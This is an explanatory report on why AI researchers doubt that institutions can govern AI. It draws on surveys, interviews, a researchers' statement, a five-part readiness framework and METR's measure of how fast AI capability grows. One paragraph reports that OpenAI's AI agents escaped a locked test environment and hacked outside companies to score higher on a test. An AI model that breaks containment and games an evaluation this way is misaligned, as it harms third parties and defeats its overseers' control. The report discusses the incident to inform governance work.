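# Why AI researchers doubt that institutions are ready to govern AI

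## Concern and readiness defined

AI governance is the steering of artificial intelligence through laws, regulators, international agreements and companies' own rules. Debate about it usually starts with what AI systems can do and what might go wrong, but much of it now concerns the institutions that would govern AI. Many of the people who doubt those institutions build AI themselves.

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun the human ability to understand or control them, and wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, added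 in a personal comment that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for." Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed alongside researchers. Because the signatories included executives and chose to sign, they are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

People at individual AI companies have made similar remarks. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor might arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for." On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace their work to give society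 time "to harden" around the new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

These remarks combine the claim that AI may do serious harm with the claim that nobody is prepared to govern it. A person can believe the first without believing the second. Most airline passengers, for example, know that aircraft can kill them but still assume that aviation regulators are competent.

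### The technology and the institutions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a rule written for "frontier" systems covers different systems each year. Only a few firms build them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers, lists five frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In this report, an AI researcher is someone who does technical research on AI, whether in a company, a university or a nonprofit. This definition excludes Altman, who is an executive, and specialists in security or foreign affairs who are asked about AI.

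Automated AI research is AI systems doing the work of developing AI. How much of it already exists depends on the definition. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a loose definition, systems that "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models," and noted a stricter one, systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Present practice fits the loose definition, since Favaro and Clark reported that in May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic did not meet the stricter definition at that point, because people there still chose which problems to work on and judged which results to trust.

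Recursive self-improvement is automated AI research in which each system helps to build a better successor. Usage of this term also varies. Favaro and Clark reserved it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied it to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and said that it "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. A reader who misses the difference will see a contradiction or think that AI has advanced much faster than it has.

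An institution is a lasting body that makes or enforces decisions for others. The ones that matter most here are:

- The European Union, whose AI Act is a binding law that covers the makers of general-purpose AI models as well as particular uses of AI.
- The US federal government and the US states. Some states have frontier AI safety laws of their own, and the lead sponsors of three of them warned about misbehaving AI agents in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
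- National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.
- The United Nations, where states can negotiate but which cannot itself compel a company to do anything.
- The frontier AI companies, so far as their boards, committees and written safety policies decide what the rest of the company may do.

The list includes the companies because they make many of the decisions first, and sometimes alone. The other institutions on the list would also mainly have to govern these companies.

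### Concern, doubt and distrust

Concern about AI is the belief that the technology may cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Doubt about institutions is the belief that the bodies needed to prevent that harm or deal with it would do the job badly. Public distrust of government is citizens' attitude toward the state in general, and AI is at most a small part of it.

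A person can hold any one of these without the others. A researcher who fears that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers, but who has worked with hospital regulators and thinks they will cope, is concerned but has no particular doubt. A colleague may have doubts without being concerned, because he thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown and expects regulators to impose paperwork that burdens small laboratories and catches nothing. A voter may have distrusted the federal government for decades and never thought about AI.

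Opinion surveys confirm that such people exist. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that roughly half of Australians are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and its companion chapter, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), reports that about two-thirds or more trust their country to regulate it. Those shares add up to more than the whole population, so some Australians must be both worried about AI and confident in their government. Some American AI experts hold the opposite combination of views. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts in 2024, mostly people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and found that 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, though only 15% were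 more concerned than excited. At least 38% of the experts (53% minus 15%) therefore doubted the government without being more concerned than excited about AI.

Unlike either of these, public distrust changes with elections. Bell (2025), *Public Trust in Government*, reports that 17% of Americans trust Washington to do what is right at least most of the time, and that since the 1970s trust has been consistently higher among supporters of the party holding the White House. Trust in the government to regulate AI follows the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Some of that may be a reasonable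 response to a change of policy, but it is hard to believe that the two groups revised their views of the government's technical ability in opposite directions for reasons that had much to do with AI. *Drivers of trust over time*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that people's trust is influenced both by their political leanings and by how reliable and responsive they find public institutions.

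A researcher can also doubt an institution without distrusting it. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, described trust and distrust as "contraries but not contradictories." Nobody can both trust and distrust the same body over the same matter, but a person can do neither. A researcher who considers a new AI agency untested does neither, and a good first year might win her over. Someone who distrusts the agency as a front for industry would dismiss the same good year as public relations.

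Keeping the three apart matters mostly because evidence about one may not be evidence about another. A poll about trust in Washington is weak evidence of whether an agency can evaluate an AI model. A researcher's fear of automated AI research isn't evidence about regulators unless the researcher also makes a claim about them, which people often do at the same time. "Adaptation lag," Field and colleagues' label for a common worry in their interviews, covers both slow institutions and a human failure to understand the technology.

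### What readiness consists of

Institutional readiness is the ability of institutions to do five things in time: notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, enforce the decision and revise it when circumstances change. This breakdown is this reference's own, and it makes a vague complaint ("they're not ready") specific enough to check.

Suppose a company's staff are testing an unreleased model and find that it can break into the control software of water-treatment plants with very little human help.

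**Notice** means that someone responsible for water plants, or for AI, hears about the finding. Even an expert regulator can't act on a finding it hasn't heard about. The company may already be using the model for its own work, which is known as internal deployment, and a law whose duties begin with public release would not then require it to tell anyone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* identifies this gap for automated AI research, which is not covered by requirements that depend on public deployment.

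The regulator now has a test report, and its staff must understand it well enough to tell whether the result is real, whether an amateur could repeat it, and which plants run the vulnerable software. If they cannot, they may file the report with routine bug notices or demand a fix for the wrong problem.

**Deciding** requires someone with legal authority to choose, for example, between blocking the release and allowing access only to people who defend water plants. They have to choose before the model is released or a rival builds a similar one. If three agencies all fully understand the danger but each believes the decision belongs to another, none of them will decide.

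**Enforce.** An order to withhold the model does little if no one can check whether the company obeys it, or if four other companies remain free to release models with the same capability.

The agency made the right decision at the time, but it must **revise** that decision when circumstances change. Six months later, the plants may have repaired their software, so the restriction is keeping a useful tool from people who need it. Or a much smaller model may have acquired the ability, so an order that applies only to large models no longer covers the danger.

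All five parts must work for the whole to succeed, which makes success less likely than people tend to expect. If each part worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole would work about 59% of the time. If four parts worked 95% of the time and one worked 30% of the time, the whole would work about 24% of the time. Making the four good parts perfect would raise that only to 30%, while improving the weak one to 60% would double it to 49%. These numbers are invented, and independence is a poor assumption, since an agency with good staff will probably do better at several of the parts at once. But one weak part can still greatly lower the chance of success, which is why a researcher can concede that governments have improved in most respects and still say they are not ready.

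The rule that one failure defeats the rest has exceptions. An agency that understands very little can still block a release out of general caution, and it may turn out to be right. But it would also block harmless models and would not know when to stop. One institution can also make up for another's failure, as when a company finds and fixes the problem without a regulator's help. Readiness therefore belongs to the whole set of institutions that face a problem, and a weak agency matters less when a stronger institution can make up for it.

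Readiness is also specific to a particular problem. A data-protection office may be well prepared for a chatbot that leaks medical records but have no means of dealing with a company whose AI systems are redesigning themselves. In *Ready for What?*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026) asked 982 people to rate how prepared the community was for up to 17 challenges in AI and robotics, from biomedicine to hospitality. About a third of the variation in the ratings came from stable differences between people, some of whom rate more generously than others. The other two-thirds came from differences in how the same person rated different challenges, though that portion includes random noise. When people rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, on a five-point scale, they rated readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. People who found everything complex did not give systematically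 lower readiness ratings overall. The participants came from an online panel and only 38 of them worked in AI or machine learning, so the study cannot show how ready anyone is for frontier AI. It does support the claim that people asked about readiness give different answers for different tasks.

### Inability and unwillingness

An institution can fail at any of the five parts because it is unable or unwilling to do the job. In the water-plant case, an agency is unable to act if none of its engineers can read the test report. It is unwilling if the engineers read the report correctly but the minister does not act on it for fear of giving another country the lead. The two failures look the same from outside because the agency does nothing in either case.

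Research on trust in government makes a similar distinction. A World Bank chapter on the OECD's work separates competence, such as reliability and responsiveness, from values, such as integrity and fairness. The phrase "distrust of government" tends to hide this difference. A civil libertarian, for example, may distrust the government's values and dread it taking control of frontier AI because she thinks it entirely capable of doing so.

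Inability and unwillingness also need different remedies. Money, staff, legal powers and access to information can fix inability. They do little to fix regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and they may even make the agency more useful to that industry. Each failure can also worsen the other. A legislature that does not want to regulate can decline to fund inspectors, and a few years later cite the resulting lack of government expertise as a reason not to regulate.

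Competition can make it hard to separate inability from unwillingness. *Pacing the Frontier* describes missing tools, which is a problem of inability. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, attributed the problem to unwillingness: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in that position is willing to stop only if its rivals do, and it cannot act on that willingness until it can check what they are doing.

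## What AI researchers report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews are a somewhat better guide to what AI researchers think than *Pacing the Frontier*, because the people running them choose whom to ask, while its signatories selected themselves. But most of the questions are about AI, and very few are about institutions. Most of the large surveys also date from 2024 or earlier, well before Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the company's code.

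### Direct questions about trust

The closest thing to a direct measure of doubt is a Pew Research Center survey question on which 53% of AI experts in the United States reported little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 1,013 experts, surveyed between August 14 and October 31, 2024, and 5,410 US adults, surveyed that August.

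If anything, AI experts were less doubtful about the government than the public was. That year, 53% of the experts had doubts, compared with 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the experts' doubt as a special warning from people who know the technology.

Both groups worried more about lax regulation than about excessive regulation. This helps to interpret the 53%, since a person who lacks confidence in the government may expect it to regulate either too much or too little. The second expectation was probably more common among the experts, though that is an inference from two separate questions.

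Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people and received 1,013 responses, about one in eight. The first invitations, in August, brought so few replies that Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and, after an experiment, offered a $25 gift card. Pew drew the names from speakers and authors at 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning research conference, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York and a University of Missouri conference on government policy and law. The "AI experts" in these figures are therefore a wider group than AI researchers, and could include bank executives and law professors.

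The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, which puts the 53% between about 50% and 56%. That range accounts only for chance variation, not for any difference between the one in eight who answered and the rest. Pew couldn't correct for such a difference because it had no reliable figures on the makeup of the profession. The mix of men and women affects at least the results on general optimism, since 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

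Pew also finished the survey days before the 2024 presidential election. Democrats and Republicans have since moved in opposite directions on this question. The experts may have shifted too, so the 53% isn't reliable evidence of their view of the government in 2026.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 about how far they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest. They placed high trust in international organizations and scientific organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A strong majority also wanted the field to prioritize AI safety research, and many of them must have trusted at least some of the bodies that might govern AI.

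Comparing these answers with the statements of 2026 doesn't show that trust collapsed. The 2019 question was about the public interest, which is mainly a matter of an institution's values. A researcher can believe that the United Nations has good intentions and still expect it to act slowly. The 2019 question was also about international bodies, while Pew's was about the US government. Both surveys could be accurate even if no researcher had changed their mind.

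### The worries of 4,260 researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers asked a more open question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, about 20 months before the paper appeared in March 2026. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses (4.3%).

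Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations and 23% in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States. The questionnaire was only in English.

The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote something. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and allowed each answer to fall into as many as three. No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The categories that bear most closely on institutions or on the pace of AI were all smaller:

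| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public understanding | 5.4% | People outside the field misunderstand AI |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Governance is too weak, too heavy or badly made |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors control AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causes a catastrophe or something irreversible |
| Profit-driven development | 3.2% | Companies put commercial aims ahead of the public interest |
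| Irresponsibility | 3.0% | Developers or users avoid or shift responsibility |
| Technology companies | 2.1% | Large companies have too much control or behave badly |
| Speed | 1.6% | The technology develops too rapidly |

The 4.0% for regulation amounts to about 150 people. All of them doubted institutions in some sense, since even those who feared heavy-handed rules expected the rule-makers to do the job badly. But the category includes people who want opposite things, and the table doesn't list them separately. One respondent feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions," which could be a complaint about too much regulation or the wrong kind.

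The 4.0% is best read as a minimum for the share of researchers who doubted institutions, because respondents could name only one worry and the question was about AI. A researcher who considered regulators hopeless but feared fake news even more would be counted under misinformation. Someone who answered "malicious use" might have expected the police to catch most of the culprits or none of them.

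The same problem affects the survey's best-known result, that roughly 3% of respondents named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the survey team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not." That goes further than the survey question allows, since existential risk may seriously worry someone even if it isn't their greatest worry.

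More of the answers may have concerned companies than regulation. Power concentration, profit-driven development and technology companies add up to 9.2%, although the true share could be as low as 3.9% if the same people gave all three answers. Responses to the closed questions also suggest concern about companies. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their real-world effects. The second result doesn't show whether respondents thought any court or regulator could hold those people responsible.

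Some researchers thought the weakness lay with the public. About 50 more people named public misunderstanding than named regulation. The team's earlier and fuller account, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), reports that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attribute people's unease about a technology to ignorance of it. It also reports that researchers and the public differ over who is responsible for making sure people use AI safely. A researcher who holds the deficit model might doubt a legislature because it listens to voters, rather than because it is slow.

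These researchers were positive about AI overall, whatever they thought of institutions. Among them, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, of 2,352 AI scientists, found that 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public.

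### What came up in 25 interviews

Interviews can reveal reasons that a survey leaves out. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss automated AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

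Interviewees raised adaptation lag, the worry that institutions and human understanding will fall behind AI, in 17 of the 25 transcripts. The only more common concern, raised in 18 transcripts, was that automated AI research would make every other AI risk worse. Interviewees mentioned power concentration in six transcripts and commercial pressure on safety in three.

None of the fourteen core questions was about whether institutions were able to govern AI. The closest were about how to reduce the risks, how well the measures would work and whether they might do more harm than good. In one way, the 17 are stronger evidence than a similar share of ticked boxes would be, because these interviewees raised the subject themselves. However, the questions on risk came at the end, after the interviewer had defined an intelligence explosion (AI building better AI, ever faster, until it no longer needs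 people) and asked whether they expected one. By then they had spent half an hour on a subject that would make most people think of slow institutions.

Field worked out the themes after conducting the interviews and decided alone which transcripts contained them, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have counted the same 17 interviewees. The theme also covers more than institutions, so someone who said only that scientists would stop understanding their own models could be among the 17. The number who specifically doubted regulators may be much lower.

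Other counts from the study show that such figures can vary widely. According to its summary, 20 of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives a figure of 14, based on the study's chart of how interviewees ranked that risk. Different methods may explain some of the gap, since Field coded the themes by hand but used Claude to sort interviewees' positions for the charts. The summary also lists power concentration among the most common concerns, although it was counted in only six transcripts. Both figures for automated AI research are majorities, but I would put little weight on the difference between, say, 60% and 80% in a group of 25.

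Not all of the interviewees expected governments to be passive. In seven transcripts, researchers suggested that a government might step in if a company tried to keep a system capable of AI research to itself. One researcher at a frontier company said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them."

The group did not reject governance altogether. Its members disagreed about red lines, but almost all favored some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Such reports do little good unless somebody can use them, so supporters presumably thought that some institution could. A former company researcher still wanted rules, but not rigid ones, and asked for "governance that can adapt as capabilities evolve."

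Field (2026) later described the result in stronger terms, writing in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worried more about automating their own job than any other. That may be right, but interviews with seven current and four former employees can't establish it for companies that employ thousands of people. The interviews are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how many are worried.

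### Company and academic researchers

The clearest split in the interviews was between researchers at frontier AI companies and academics. Everyone interviewed from a frontier company had thought about AI improving itself, and they said they discussed it regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university meant risking "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

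Interviewees offered different explanations. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched the models improve year after year and had seen the arguments for an imminent slowdown fail. The more skeptical interviewees said that a company that depends on investors gains by exaggerating what its systems will soon do. Some company researchers added that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations are compatible, since company researchers may have better evidence than anyone else and also be the most inclined to overrate it.

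The split affects how to read their doubts about institutions, because whether an institution can keep up depends on the speed of AI as well as its own. Suppose two researchers agree that a legislature needs three years to pass a serious law, but one expects AI to do most AI research within a year and the other expects this to take fifteen years. The first will call the legislature unprepared and the second will not. I suspect that a fair amount of the apparent disagreement about governments is disagreement about AI, a subject on which company researchers at least have direct experience.

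Opinions varied within both camps. One frontier company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible, and criticized the idea that somebody would switch on self-improvement and find that it worked. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Interviewees who knew the Chinese and European research communities said that skepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there, so the divide may be partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, though there were too few of these interviewees to tell.

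McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Because a company's own safety governance is one of the institutions in question, academics can't be described simply as the less worried group. They seem to worry less about runaway progress and more about who is in charge of it. The survey doesn't show whether company employees have good reason for their greater confidence, having seen the safety work from the inside, or are just reluctant to think badly of their employers.

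The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found smaller differences. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of academic researchers (47%) and industry researchers (43%) said that companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images. Researchers in firms were also more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%). This seems at odds with the idea that company researchers believe in AI and academics are skeptical, but "firms" here means businesses of any kind. The group could include an engineer at an insurance company who has to explain to managers what AI can't do, a job that has little in common with training frontier models.

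### Slowing down, and forecasts

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. "Slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a few extra months of testing before a release to a complete ban. The significance of the result depends heavily on how many respondents chose each option and how they were recruited.

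Wanting a slowdown also isn't the same as doubting institutions. Some supporters may think governments are badly behind and need time to catch up, which is roughly the reasoning in *Pacing the Frontier*. Others may have no view of governments and simply want more time for technical safety research. Wanting a slowdown is even in some tension with doubting institutions, because someone has to organize and enforce the slowdown across competing companies. A researcher who thought no institution could do anything competently would have little reason to expect one to manage this.

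The 2024 survey asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. About four in ten researchers were against this and 29% were in favor, according to Tech Brew (2025), and those who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable were more likely to want fast development. The two surveys' questions are too different to establish that support for slowing down rose from about 40% to over 50%, because a person who is content with the present pace can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. Opinion may well have moved in that direction, however.

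Other studies collect predictions. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each answer depends on both how dangerous the researcher thinks the technology is and whether they expect anyone to control it in time. A researcher who answers 10% might think the technology very dangerous and governments fairly capable, or the reverse. The estimates probably reflect some doubt about institutions, but there is no way to separate it from the rest of the answer.

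The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month, so it covers more than AI researchers. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Panelists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

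This fear is about how AI might change institutions, or how they might use it. A government could be capable of regulating AI companies and still use AI to watch its citizens, and the people who fear this most may be among those who least want governments to control the technology. Without the assumption of rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

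The panel has also produced evidence that experts underestimate how fast AI is advancing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results that came in soon after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were much too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

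One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast. But if experts tend to underestimate the speed of AI progress, their doubts about institutions may be too mild, at least where those doubts rest on speed. Institutions that relied on the panel's typical forecast in 2025 would have planned for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

### What the studies leave unmeasured

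Few studies have asked AI researchers directly whether institutions are ready to govern AI and, if not, why. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI governance, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI's development. There is no comparable figure for AI researchers.

Pew's confidence question comes closest to addressing this doubt, but an answer of "little" doesn't give the reason. The respondent might be thinking of a legislature that takes years to act, an agency with no engineers or a White House that doesn't want to regulate. Pew also interviewed 30 of its experts for about half an hour each, with regulation as one of four topics, but it used the interviews for illustrative quotations and did not count how often each reason came up.

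The surveys and interviews include few people identifiable as working on frontier AI. Over three-quarters of the respondents to the 2024 survey worked in universities or research organizations, and Pew's company experts could work for any business that uses AI. Field's group includes only seven current employees of frontier AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views may become harder to hear as companies, which have reasons to encourage secrecy, take over more of the research.

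The reasons that researchers give for their doubts come mostly from interviews, free-text answers and signed statements. These sources show what the arguments are, but they are a poor guide to how common each one is, because people who agree to an hour's interview about runaway AI or sign a public warning have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues and may worry about it more. A better survey would take a random sample of technical staff at the frontier AI companies and ask about one institution and one task at a time. For example, it could ask whether a particular agency could tell if a company had automated most of its research, and then ask those who said no whether the agency lacked the staff, the legal powers or the will.

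## Whether institutions can keep pace

A fear of falling behind came up in most of Field and colleagues' interviews with AI researchers. The argument behind it runs roughly like this:

1. What AI systems can do changes a great deal within months.
2. Laws and treaties take years.
3. A rule that legislators write for one generation of systems will therefore apply to a later one, which may be dangerous in different ways.
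4. Automated AI research would speed up the technology without speeding up the legislature.

If all of this is right, institutions are already behind and will fall further behind, even if nobody in them is lazy or corrupt. A parliament made up entirely of computer scientists would still need time for hearings, amendments and votes, and companies would still need time to comply.

### Older versions of the argument

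The British technology scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have kept private cars out of its center with little disruption, but few people could have foreseen the smog and traffic deaths that would have justified a ban. By 1970 these harms were obvious, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could only leave by car.

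This is Collingridge's dilemma of control. A former frontier company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed applied similar reasoning to red lines: "Setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development," while late ones are "useless when you actually need them." Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies they can easily correct later, since they will probably get some things wrong. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

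Legal scholars later called the growing gap between technology and law the "pacing problem." In a 2011 book on the subject, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, attributed it to laws that assume technology will stay roughly as it is and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adjust.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma have different causes, though they are easily confused. Collingridge's dilemma comes from a lack of knowledge, so a government that could pass a law overnight would still face it, whereas the pacing problem comes from a lack of speed and would remain even if the government knew exactly what was coming.

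In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describe an "evidence dilemma." A government that acts on thin evidence may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, AI may cause harm first. When a technology changes slowly, waiting two years for a good study carries little risk. AI changes so quickly that the study will describe systems companies have since replaced, and the government will have to guess whether the findings still hold.

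Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that reached a similar view. The panel, whose 40 experts come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on July 1, 2026. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel found that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities and that policymakers cannot govern what they do not understand. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that the panel also warned that the chance to write common rules may not last long.

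The panel's judgment deserves some weight because its members come from so many countries, but it isn't fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, since Bengio helped to lead both. Only part of the panel's judgment concerns speed. Passing laws faster wouldn't help policymakers understand AI, and might do harm by letting them act on their mistakes sooner. The panel also illustrates the evidence dilemma. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, when much of the report's evidence will be about superseded models.

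### How far AI moves while legislators write a law

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to make, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the rule is finished.

The best-known candidate for such a measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A system with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the system may finish in minutes. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

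The EU's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grew by a factor of 2^(39/7), or about 48, in that time.

METR has since found faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added more long tasks, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data as of October 2026 put it at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

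| Time needed to make a rule | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| 39 months | 48 times | about 600 times |

The 48 and the 600 apply to different periods, so the 600 does not correct the 48. The slower rate covers the years in which the EU wrote its Act. The faster rate projects what would happen while a similar law was written starting now, if the recent trend lasted for more than three more years. That is a big assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The confidence interval alone gives a range of about 190 to about 2,900 around the 600. METR's estimate for models since 2024 is faster still, at 89 days, which would give more than 11,000.

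Measurements provide a check on these extrapolations. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated about 17 hours. The horizon had grown roughly 300-fold in 37 months, slightly less time than the EU needed for its AI Act.

Growth is exponential in the time it takes to make a rule, so halving that time reduces the growth to its square root. If a faster procedure produced a law in 20 months instead of 39, growth over that period would be about 25 times rather than 600.

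Automated AI research could instead shorten the doubling time. If it halved the doubling time, the growth factor over a one-year rulemaking would be squared, rising from about 7 to about 50. In November 2026 a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This doesn't justify squaring the current figures, because METR's measured trend already includes whatever help AI was giving its developers at the time.

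### What the measure leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how dangerous or useful the system is, and METR warns against several ways of overreading it. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

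A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for anything important. At 80% reliability, the early Mythos Preview's horizon was about 3 hours, compared with 17 hours at 50%. METR says the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the stricter standard affects the horizon's length much more than its growth rate.

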